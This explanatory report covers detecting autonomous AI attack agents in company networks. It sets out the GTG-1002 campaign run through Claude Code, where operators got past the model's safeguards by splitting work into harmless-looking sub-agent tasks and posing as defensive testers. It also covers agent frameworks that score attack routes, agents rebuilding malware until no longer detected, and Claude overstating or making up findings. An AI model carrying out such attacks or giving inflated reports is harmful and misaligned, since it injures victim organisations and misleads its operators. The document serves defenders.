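# Defending enterprise networks against autonomous AI attackers

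## How network intrusions unfold and how defenders look for them

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, accounts or data. It usually takes several steps, because intruders seldom get in at the point where anything valuable is kept. For decades, either a person chose each step or a programmer fixed the steps in advance in malware. Since 2025, some intruders have left much of this choice to attack agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a step, read the result and plan again. Companies still depend largely on logs and alarms that they built with human intruders in mind, and enough cases have now been documented to assess how well these work against agents.

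### One company, one intrusion

Larkfield is a fictional company of 400 people that sells booking software to dentists. Its staff work on laptops, and an identity system controls who or what may log in and with which rights. Developers keep the source code in a repository. A build pipeline takes each new version from the repository, tests it and installs it in the company's cloud account, where the product runs as a set of cloud workloads, which are programs on rented infrastructure with their own credentials. The pipeline also has credentials. It logs in with a service account, which is an account that only software uses.

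An intrusion starts with first access. For example, a developer searches for a common remote-login tool, clicks on an advertisement and installs a doctored copy. The tool works, but it also opens a channel to an intruder, who can now do on that laptop whatever the developer can do. This example is close to a real ransomware case in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Other ways in are more common. Among Mandiant's 2025 investigations with a known starting point, 32% began with a software flaw, 11% with voice phishing and 9% with stolen credentials. In voice phishing, a caller persuades an employee or the help desk to reveal or reset a password.

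The intruder then tries to find out which machines answer on the office network, which repositories this developer can open, and which accounts hold administrator rights. Finding out which systems, accounts and permissions exist before acting on them is called reconnaissance. Most of it consists of the same requests that staff and software send to those systems all day.

Next, the intruder steals credentials. The laptop's browser holds session tokens, small pieces of data that prove the developer has already logged in. An old configuration file in the repository holds a more useful credential, a key to the build pipeline's service account. The intruder uses this key to enter the pipeline, and from there gets into the cloud account. Moving from one compromised machine, account or service to others inside the same organisation is called lateral movement.

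Two years earlier, during a migration, an engineer gave the pipeline's service account the right to create other accounts, and nobody revoked it. The intruder uses that right to create an account that can read a single backup store. The next day the new account can read a second store, and the day after that it can change its own permissions. Defenders call this gradual growth privilege creep. Each step looks minor, but together they give the intruder control of the cloud account. Legitimate accounts also accumulate rights this way, which is how the pipeline's service account ended up with more than it needed.

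Finally, the intruder copies the customer database to storage outside the company. Larkfield finds out eleven days later, when someone in finance questions the cloud bill. Other intruders would have encrypted the systems for ransom or quietly stayed in the network. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, and the stolen data included credentials and reconnaissance data for use in the next move. Real intrusions are also less linear than this one, because after every move the intruder has new rights in a new place and starts looking around again.

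### Why identity is the main route

The only malware in the Larkfield story is the doctored tool. Every later step uses valid credentials and ordinary functions of the company's systems, an approach known as living off the land. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020, and abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of cloud incidents.

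An identity system checks a credential but cannot check who holds it. Once the pipeline's key passes the check, every later request carries the service account's name, and the cloud grants whatever that account is allowed. A second factor, such as a code on a phone, helps only at login. It doesn't stop an intruder who steals a session token, because the token is issued after login, and it doesn't protect a service account, which has no phone to receive a code. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Google's summary of the Mandiant findings, describes intruders who collect long-lived tokens to get around these checks, and others who steal a software vendor's keys and use them to enter its customers' systems. In one 2025 campaign that Mandiant investigated, a group took authentication tokens from a software provider, used them to download its customers' code repositories, and searched the code for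 more keys.

Mandiant's 9% figure for stolen credentials understates their role in intrusions, because it covers only initial access and attackers use credentials mostly afterwards. The figure also leaves out voice phishing, which Mandiant counts separately even though it often leads to a password reset and so to a valid login.

### What the logs record

Nearly every step at Larkfield left a record, but no single log held them all. Endpoint logs come from software on laptops and servers, usually an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, and show which programs started, what started them, and which files and connections they opened. Authentication logs come from the identity system and record the account, time, source address and method of each login, and whether it succeeded. A cloud audit log records requests to the cloud provider's controls, such as creating a machine, reading a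 data store or changing a permission, along with the identity behind each request. Network logs show which address connected to which, when, and how much data passed, but seldom the contents, since most programs now encrypt their traffic. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, government guidance from May 2025, groups logs in much the same way. A SIEM is the central system in which a company gathers its logs and runs its alarms.

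| Step at Larkfield | Where the trace lies | Harmless event with the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored tool runs | Endpoint: new program, new outbound connection | A developer installs a tool |
| Intruder lists accounts and repositories | Authentication and repository logs: many lookups from one account | A new employee finds their way around |
| Intruder reads the pipeline's key in an old file | Repository log: one download | A developer copies the repository |
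| Intruder logs in with the key | Authentication: service account, unfamiliar address | An engineer repairs the pipeline from home |
| New account gains rights | Cloud audit: three permission changes in three days | A team sets up a project |
| Database leaves the company | Cloud audit and network: large read, large transfer | A backup runs |

The right-hand column shows why detection is difficult. Some places also have no log at all. EDR software does not run on many routers, firewalls and similar appliances, and Mandiant describes an espionage group that operated from such devices for that reason. From there the group reached the servers that manage virtual machines, cloned the machines that held the company's passwords, and read the clones while they were switched off, so no security software was running on them to raise an alarm.

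Logs can also expire before an intrusion is discovered. Kutscher reports that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM have stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while logs are usually kept for 90 days, so the record of how they got in is gone by then. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* describes a baseline for US federal agencies that keeps logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Even under this baseline, logs from the first weeks of such a stay would be lost.

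### A shared catalogue of techniques

Defenders need common names for what intruders do so that they can compare intrusions. Most use ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks. It groups intruders' techniques under tactics, which are the purposes the techniques serve, such as lateral movement. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks. They also add an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI. The catalogue includes 106 kinds of log data, such as the start of a process or the creation of a logon session, so that a company can check which techniques would show up in its logs. Mandiant also classifies its cases by ATT&CK technique. Intruders used command-line or scripting tools in 45.9% of its 2025 investigations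 and remote-login services in 30.6%. However, the number of techniques an intruder uses is a poor measure of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis for the AI company Anthropic, sorts attacks that involved AI into the catalogue. The resulting patterns go against the usual assumption that an intruder's sophistication or range of techniques indicates the risk.

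### Rules and baselines

Software that watches the logs works in one of two ways. Rule-based detection raises an alert when an event or a count matches a condition that someone wrote in advance. Larkfield might have a rule that raises an alert when any account joins the administrators' group outside a maintenance window. Such a rule uses few resources, runs quickly and is easy to explain to the person who gets the alert at night. But it would have missed the intrusion, because the intruder built up the new account's rights separately, without using that group.

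Baseline-driven detection raises an alert when an account or machine departs from its own past behaviour or that of its peers. Suppose the pipeline's service account has read from three or four storage areas a day for the past month, and today it reads from sixty. The jump would raise an alert without anyone having to foresee that particular misuse. A baseline works only if its entity, feature (what is measured about the entity) and time window are all chosen precisely. In this example, the entity is the service account, the feature is the number of storage areas it reads in a day, and the time window is the past thirty days.

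*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who proposed searching audit records for use outside normal hours and for abnormal frequency of use, volumes of data and patterns of access. Those four categories still describe most features in use, although some newer systems also measure the path of successive logins. The period of past activity used as a baseline is hard to choose. If it is too short to include last quarter's accounts run, the system flags the next one, but a ‌longer period makes the system slower to adjust when an employee changes jobs. An intruder who moves slowly enough can also shift the baseline, so that each day's activity looks much like the previous day's.

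Kutscher advises companies to move from fixed lists of known-bad addresses and files towards baselines of normal activity, because intruders now change their addresses and files too quickly. That seems right for an intruder with valid credentials, where there may be no bad file to list. But a baseline flags anything unusual, and in a company of any size something unusual happens every few minutes. Mandiant's modest remedy is to give staff approved tools from a central store, so that normal activity varies less and a strange program stands out more. At Larkfield, the developer might then never have seen the advertisement.

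### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if what it looks for is rare enough. Take a company with 1,000,000 logins a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile logins and has a false positive rate (the share of harmless events that it flags) of 0.1%. Of the 10 hostile logins it flags 9.9 on average. Of the 999,990 harmless ones it flags about 1,000. The chance that a given alert is real is therefore

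9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

If *h* is the hostile share of all events, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*). With *h* at one in 100,000, false alerts far outnumber real ones. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need 168 hours to review one day's alerts.

By the same formula, lowering the false positive rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. Perfect detection would add only a tenth of a true alert per day. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, would leave 10 false alerts beside the 9.9 true ones, so about half of all alerts would be real. Axelsson drew the same conclusion from a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions that touched ten records each. With perfect detection, two thirds of alarms would be real at one false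 alarm per 100,000 records, but only 2% at one per 1,000. Axelsson doubted that even rule-based detection could reach one in 100,000 while still catching half of all intrusions, and expected staff to learn to ignore the alarm. Mandiant now calls this alert fatigue, in which analysts grow numb to alerts, or let them pile up and close them in bulk.

The defender's position is somewhat better than this arithmetic suggests, because catching one of the ten hostile logins may be enough to start an investigation. A stricter detector that caught only half of them, with one false alarm per 100,000 logins, would give 5 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, which a small team can handle. But ten logins with the same stolen key tend to look alike, so a detector that misses the first will probably miss the rest. The chance of missing all ten is therefore higher than the roughly one in a thousand it would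 be if the logins were independent.

Defenders can also combine weak signals from several logs. *Attackers Went Agentic First*, an article by the security vendor Binary Defense, gives the hypothetical example of a script that runs at 3:02 on a Saturday night, a setting at 3:03 that makes a program restart by itself, and an outbound connection at 3:04, all from an account that has never been used at that hour. Each alert alone means little. If each occurred by accident on 1% of nights, independently of the others, all three would coincide on one night in a million. False alarms would be more frequent in practice, because a botched software update could trigger all three alerts, but combining the signals still reduces them. To do this, defenders need endpoint, identity and network logs in one place.

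The base rate also depends on the intruder's behaviour. If the intruder in the worked example had made 1,000 hostile logins in a day instead of 10, the same detector would have flagged 990 of them, and half of all alerts would have been real. Noisy behaviour helps the defender, so one of the main things to find out about an attack agent is how much noise it makes.

### Scripts, chatbots and attack agents

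Worms have spread between machines without human help since the 1980s. An attack agent differs from such earlier automated attacks because it reads the result of each step and decides on the next. A script's author makes those decisions before the script runs. If Larkfield had already replaced the pipeline's key, a script that relied on the key would have stopped or kept trying it. A person with a chatbot would have pasted in the error message, read the advice, picked a suggestion and typed it, working at human speed and stopping to sleep. An attack agent would have read the error itself and might have gone back to the repository to look for another key. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar distinction between older software agents, which followed predefined rules and adapted poorly, and those driven by a language model.

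Much of what the press calls AI hacking is not autonomous. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the criminal group PUNK SPIDER used AI-generated scripts to speed up credential theft and erase evidence, but people ran the intrusion. Mandiant found a credential stealer, QUIETVAULT, that checks an infected machine for AI command-line tools and has them search for configuration files. This is closer to autonomy, but the malware's author wrote the prompt in advance and a script set the order of steps. Some attacks that do count as autonomous still involve people, with an agent doing most of the work and a person approving the main decisions.

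In principle, a rule that expects steps in a fixed order may reliably catch a script but sometimes miss an agent. An agent also does not need to wait for a person to read, think and type, which can shorten the gaps between steps when defenders have traditionally done their work.

### How fast intruders move and how long they stay

Those gaps were already shrinking. The usual measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another system. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal intrusions at 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest case took 27 seconds. The averages exclude state espionage, and breakout time doesn't cover some of the quickest thefts, in which the intruder never moves to another system. A group that CrowdStrike calls CHATTY SPIDER steals only from the first machine and the shared folders it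 can reach. In one case, the group persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant remote access and within four minutes was trying to send files out.

Mandiant measures the time from first access to the point where a second group takes over from the one that broke in, typically to deploy ransomware. This happened in 9% of its 2025 cases, with a median time of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Mandiant dates the hand-off from the second group's earliest trace, which is often malware that the first group's software installs automatically on the second group's behalf, so the second group may not start work until well after the recorded hand-off. In one 2025 case, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after infection, and the second group began to act 45 minutes later.

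Dwell time, from first access to discovery, is far longer. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 9 days when the victim discovered the breach itself, 25 when an outsider such as the police reported it, and 7 when the intruder revealed it, usually with a ransom note. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Since the average breakout takes half an hour, intruders can often move freely through a network long before anyone discovers them.

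These figures cover intruders of every kind, most of them people with ordinary tools, and nobody has yet published equivalents for attack agents alone. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but that label covers anyone who used AI for any part of the work, even just to draft a phishing message. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The figures are best read as the pace defenders already had to match before attackers began using agents.

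Some do match it. One company in Mandiant's files suffered two intrusions in quick succession, both from doctored downloads like the one at Larkfield. The first ended in ransomware. The security team was already on alert when the second group arrived, and containment (cutting off an intruder by revoking credentials, ending sessions and isolating systems) took less than two hours from that point. By then the intruders had moved laterally, created new accounts and started trying to collect credentials.

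## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Claude Code runs commands, reads the output and writes software, so it can also carry out attacks if given the right tools. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made decisions at a few approval points. In an earlier case, which Anthropic published that summer, people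 directed the operation throughout.

### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

The group built its framework mostly from ordinary parts. The tools were largely open-source programs that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own programming went into connecting them to the model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model call outside software. At the centre was an orchestrator, which keeps track of the whole attack and hands out the work. The cycle ran roughly like this:

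1. An operator enters a target, and the orchestrator opens a record for it.
2. The orchestrator picks a task that fits what the record already holds, such as finding out which services answer at a range of addresses.
3. A sub-agent, which is a separate session of Claude with only that task in view, runs the tools, reads the output and returns a result.
4. The orchestrator adds the result to the record and chooses the next task from it. Before some tasks it waits for a person's approval.

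At Larkfield, a sub-agent searching the repository might return a key from an old configuration file. The next task would be to test the key and, if it worked, list what it could reach. If the key had expired, the record would still hold every other lead. The record also let the group resume a campaign after a break. The framework kept a separate record for each target so that it could work on several in parallel.

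Splitting the work also helped the group get past Claude's training against harmful requests. Administrators scan networks, test logins and summarise databases every day, and a sub-agent given only one of these tasks could not see that it was part of an attack. A company that checks its log entries one at a time can miss an attack for much the same reason. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with a defensive test.

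It is less clear how much of the planning the model did. Anthropic says Claude broke the attack into tasks, but also calls it an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system that tracked the attack's state and managed the move from phase to phase. If ordinary code fixed the order of the phases, the model mainly decided the steps within each one. A defender could then still expect reconnaissance before credential theft, but could not predict the individual steps.

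### What people approved

People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic gives timings for two typical sequences. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing and testing an exploit, getting in and looking around, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials and extracting and sorting its contents, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes. By these figures, the person accounted for between 1% and 14% of the combined time in each sequence.

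Claude tested the exploit and received a response before anyone approved its use. In the database sequence, it created a backdoor account and downloaded the results before a person approved the final selection of data. Defenders therefore cannot count on a human decision to delay the first harmful step, and a pause in the logs may mean that the intruder is reviewing what the agent has already taken.

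### Mapping which credential opens what

With approval to go on, Claude collected credentials from internal services and configuration files. It then tried them on the systems it had found, including databases, internal programming interfaces, logging systems and the registries that store packaged software. From the results it worked out which credential opened which service, and with what rights. For Larkfield, such a map might look like this:

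| Credential | Source code | Build pipeline | Cloud controls | Customer database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's session token | Read and write | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Pipeline's service account | Read | Full control | Can create accounts | Refused |
| Account the intruder created | Refused | Refused | Read | Read |

With a map like this, the agent can look up its route from the developer's token to the pipeline's key, then to a new account, and then to the customer database.

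Half of the twelve login attempts summarized in this small table fail. The number of attempts is the number of credentials times the number of services, so testing 12 credentials on 40 services takes 480 logins. An agent making two attempts a second would finish in four minutes. A person making one a minute would need eight hours, and would more likely try only the few combinations that seemed most likely to work.

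### What a victim's logs could show

Anthropic published no victim's logs, so defenders have to infer the traces from what Claude did. The most useful trace is probably one account trying many unrelated services. Larkfield's pipeline account normally logs in to the same three systems. If it tries forty in ten minutes, a baseline of distinct services per account per hour will catch the jump. A rule that counts failed logins on each service will probably miss it, because each service records only one or two failures. A baseline built only on the identity system's log will miss logins to databases that keep their own passwords.

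The campaign's speed is only a rough guide to how much noise reached each victim's network. Anthropic recorded thousands of requests at peak times, at several operations a second, but it measured them on its own side and across all the targets. One request to the model may start a scan that makes thousands of connections, or may only ask for a summary of a file. The peaks may also have been short, since 5,000 requests at two a second take about 42 minutes. Experiments on test networks give a better measure of the noise a victim receives.

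Claude also kept its working context across sessions that spanned several days. If someone uses an employee's account to explore the network through two nights and a weekend, that should attract attention. The same hours are little evidence of an attack on a service account, which may run backups overnight.

Claude's errors would have added to the traces, since testing an invented password produces a failed login. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

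### How Anthropic found the campaign

Anthropic says that sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It could see the prompts and the activity against many targets together, which no victim could. Besides the request rates, it points out that far more data went into the model than text came out, which fits a model sorting stolen files better than one explaining things to a reader. Anthropic does not report whether any victim had noticed the intruder first, or how long the group had been active.

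Banning the accounts stopped the attackers from using the agent but did not necessarily end their access to victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed footholds to other teams for longer operations, which might have been much quieter than the original intrusion. A victim would still have had to find the backdoor accounts, revoke the stolen credentials and check what else those credentials opened.

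### The argument over the evidence

Much of the early reaction took the announcement at face value. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) noted that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks to be 12 to 18 months away, and concluded that the timeline had shrunk. Some security researchers objected that the report gave defenders too little to search for and that outsiders could not check how autonomous the campaign had been.

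The complaint about missing evidence is fair. Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, technical details such as addresses, domains and file fingerprints that a company can look up in its logs. Such a list might have gone out of date quickly, and the group mostly used tools that many legitimate testers also use. But Anthropic also left out figures that would have stayed useful for longer, such as how many logins an agent attempted at one victim in an hour, or how many failed.

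The published evidence supports part of Anthropic's claim about autonomy. The request rate was too high for a person to have typed each command, but an ordinary scanner is just as fast. The timings are better evidence because they show hours of varied work by the model and minutes of human review. However, Anthropic does not say whether "80 to 90%" refers to hours, requests or completed tasks, and each would give a different number. The session records could show who chose each step, but Anthropic has not published them. It seems safe to conclude that the model did most of the hands-on work, though not to rely on the exact percentage.

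### A government network in Taiwan

Ten months later, an attack on the Taiwanese government used a similar design. This time the best evidence came from the attackers' own files. The Israeli company Dream recovered an archive of about 1,400 of them and published its analysis on 12 August 2026, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the campaign to 1–4 July.

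SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) details Dream's findings. The attackers built their framework from Hermes and OpenClaw, two agent platforms that anyone can download. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, each with its own target or technique. In 12 waves, the agents mapped 21 connected systems from a single web portal, broke into 85 employee accounts with predictable passwords, and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) names the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency among the targets. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the attackers moved from the first systems into the nuclear agency and at least seven energy companies, but SecureWorld describes only scans of such organisations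 for the same weaknesses.

The archive shows more of how the agents chose their next step than Anthropic's report does. The framework gave each finding a confidence rating and each possible route a score. If *c* of a route's *n* steps have worked in tests, and *b* is the estimated chance of an obstacle that the agents cannot get round, the score is roughly

(*c* / *n*) × (1 − *b*).

The formula presumably multiplies the share of a route's steps that are confirmed by the chance that there is no obstacle. SecureWorld describes multiplying by the chance of an obstacle, but that would rank hopeless routes highest. A four-step route with three steps confirmed and a 20% chance of an obstacle scores 0.60, so it comes before a two-step route with one step confirmed and a 10% chance, which scores 0.45. If a test then fails and the estimated chance of an obstacle on the longer route rises to 90%, its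 score drops to 0.075 and the agents switch to the shorter one. A defender who blocks one route may therefore see the next attempt somewhere quite different.

The framework calculated a 99% chance of success for its best route, which led from an employee account through the government's single sign-on into internal systems. The route worked for 84 of the 85 accounts. This is weak evidence that the framework's estimates were well calibrated, because all the accounts relied on the same trust between the login service and the systems behind it. The result was close to a single test repeated 85 times. More important for defenders, the internal systems required no further proof of identity. Another check at that point could have confined the intruder to the portal.

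The agents also discarded seven false findings, including a supposed database flaw that was really a mail server timing out. Other frameworks check their findings less well. *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents to Attack Government* (Kathir, 2026) describes SecFlow, an orchestrator that the security company Hunt.io found in attackers' exposed workspaces. Its agents accepted one false report of a vulnerability, and because they shared their results, the mistake led to more than 27 failed tests. Repeated attempts to exploit software that a company doesn't have, or has already patched, can reveal the intruder.

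The traces in Taiwan would also have differed from those of GTG-1002. Guessing passwords for many employees causes failed logins across many accounts at one portal before any single account behaves oddly inside the network. Tenable recommends alerts for mass credential testing, rapid listing of APIs, and scans of several connected systems within minutes of a first compromise. It warns that such traffic closely resembles authorised security testing, so a company needs to know when its own testers are working.

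On 13 August, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack, but in more cautious terms than the headlines. The ministry found that the attack combined manual operations with AI agents (Al-Monitor, 2026). Its cyber security institute began issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the last wave by Tenable's dating. The ministry says its own monitoring unit detected the attacks in July, but Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the *Financial Times* credits Dream with detecting them first. The ministry also found that the agents used backup and test systems to reach other systems. Companies often watch backup and test systems less closely than the ones their customers use.

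Tenable calls the campaign "near-autonomous", which seems the better description because people selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the framework and told the underlying model that the work was an authorised test. According to accounts of Dream's findings, the campaign used a score to determine when to go ahead, whereas GTG-1002 used a human reviewer. Dream named no state or group. It found internal notes in Simplified Chinese, which suggests a Chinese-speaking operator, but according to Tenable no second company has confirmed a link to the Chinese state.

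### What had changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the operating model of GTG-1002 has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Public frameworks now provide much of what that group had to build. One Chinese-speaking team, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and ran what Anthropic calls agent swarms, made up of a lead agent and many sub-agents. A lone French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, from a separate investigation, describes one operator who had 12 agents and whose targets in 11 countries included Taiwan's emergency services.

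Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what is typical. For scale, Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

The fastest cases leave defenders little time to investigate. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion, went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another intrusion, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In an operation that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, agents watched whether security products recognised the malware, then altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected, which makes fixed lists of known-bad files go out of date even sooner.

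People still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. Anthropic found that more autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm, since people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. One complaint about the 2025 publication was that it lacked indicators of compromise, such as attackers' addresses, and the newer report includes them for several cases.

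The AI provider detected GTG-1002, but this kind of detection has become less dependable. Kathir reports that SecFlow's operators could switch between Claude and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek without changing the rest of the system, so a ban by one provider would not necessarily stop an attack. Other attackers use stolen access. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys to AI services, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's AI keys after finding them. The provider then sees the requests under a legitimate customer's name, mixed with that customer's normal traffic. The customer may be better placed to notice the misuse if it compares its AI bill with the expected usage of its own software.

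## What attack agents achieve on test networks and how much noise they make

Researchers who run an attack agent on their own network can record every login and failure that published accounts of real intrusions leave out. So far they have mostly measured how far the agents get, and only a few tests give any idea of how many alarms the agents would set off.

### Incalmo

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 emulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each for *Incalmo*, a project led from Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had to copy out important files in ten of the networks and take full control of important machines in the other thirty. All the weaknesses were known ones, such as unpatched software and passwords in plain text files. One network imitated that of Equifax, the American credit agency. In 2017 intruders entered Equifax's network through an unpatched web server,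 found passwords on it and used them to take data from 48 databases.

The researchers first let language models write commands directly, using a prompt an expert had helped write. The best combination used Anthropic's Sonnet 4, and it reached an important file or machine in only 3 of the 40 networks. In the runs whose logs the researchers studied, between 47% and 90% of the commands did not advance the attack, depending on the model and the network. The models guessed passwords for random machines and attacked services that had no flaws. They also lost track of what they were doing as output accumulated. One command returned 30,000 characters of file paths.

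Incalmo puts a layer of software between the model and the network:

1. The model states an intention. It has five to choose from: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, or copy data out.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, turns the intention into commands that are known to work.
3. A database stores every machine, service and credential found so far, and a second program works out which routes they open.
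4. The model queries both before it states the next intention.

With this layer, the same model succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. It had five attempts at each network, of up to 75 minutes each. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost $15 or less. The measure of success is lenient, because getting one important file or machine in one of the five attempts was enough. All five attempts succeeded in 28 networks, but the agent got every important file and machine in only 9, even with the five attempts combined.

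Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the layer to see which mattered. Without the five intentions, none of the ten models got anything in any of the ten networks. Without direct access to the database and the route finder, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks. Small models with the full layer did better than large ones without it. Much of an attack agent's ability in 2025 therefore came from the software around the model, which fits the effort GTG-1002's operators put into their orchestrator.

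The test networks had no defenders, and the design did not account for detection. The runs would probably have been easy to detect. One small model infected the same 15 web servers twice. In the Equifax imitation, the agent took data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes. A web server that opens remote-login sessions to dozens of database machines within an hour should stand out against almost any baseline, though nobody tested this.

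### A later model without the layer

A year after the first Incalmo results, Anthropic reported that its newer models could sometimes manage without such help. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's January announcement that current Claude models could use standard open-source tools to carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines.

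Anthropic compared two models on the Equifax imitation. The older Sonnet 3.5, with a command line and standard testing tools, searched its own machine for passwords, concluded that the environment was too restricted and gave up before scanning the target. Sonnet 4.5 scanned the target in about two minutes and identified the web server's software from its responses. It recalled the flaw in that software, wrote a working exploit, found login keys on the server and used them to reach the databases.

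The model succeeded in two of five attempts. Without the Incalmo layer, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks Anthropic tried. It is also unclear how complete the successes were, because the announcement refers to all the simulated personal data, while the comparison lists "2+ database files". These networks also had no active defences.

A more capable model may also be quieter, even if no one instructs it to be. If 90% of an agent's commands are useless, it issues ten commands for every one that advances the attack. If 47% are useless, it issues about two, so the same intrusion leaves roughly a fifth of the traces. Detection that depends on an agent's mistakes will therefore probably weaken as models improve.

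### "The Last Ones" and its successors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has published the longest series of results on a single test network. The network, called The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The agent starts with a foothold inside. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it must then take sensitive data from a protected internal database, which involves 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

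No model had finished the course before April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had finished it in three of ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had finished it in six of ten.

| Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 of 32 steps on average |
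| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April) | 22 steps on average, all 32 in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | All 32 in 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | All 32 in 6 of 10 runs |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 (by July) | Nearly all the steps |

With only ten runs, even the difference between three and six successes could be chance. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two successes out of ten for GPT-5.5, while AISI later reported three. The trend across models is much more reliable. The last row of the table is based on The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, which describes both models as nearly completing the simulation.

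Models also get further with more tokens. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects a larger budget would have helped. An agent that seems stuck may get through later if its operator keeps paying. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full run at only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

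An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of producing at least one success. Failures on the test network only use up tokens, but in a company each one would also leave traces, and the first set might lead the defenders to close the route.

The Last Ones lacks active defenders and defensive software, and a model loses no points for actions that would raise an alert. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended company.

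AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), covers its hardest network so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately built attack route. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against misuse switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly finished The Last Ones, never solved it. The result answers an old objection to simulated networks, that the agent only finds a route built for it. But the number of solved runs doesn't show how much noise the models made.

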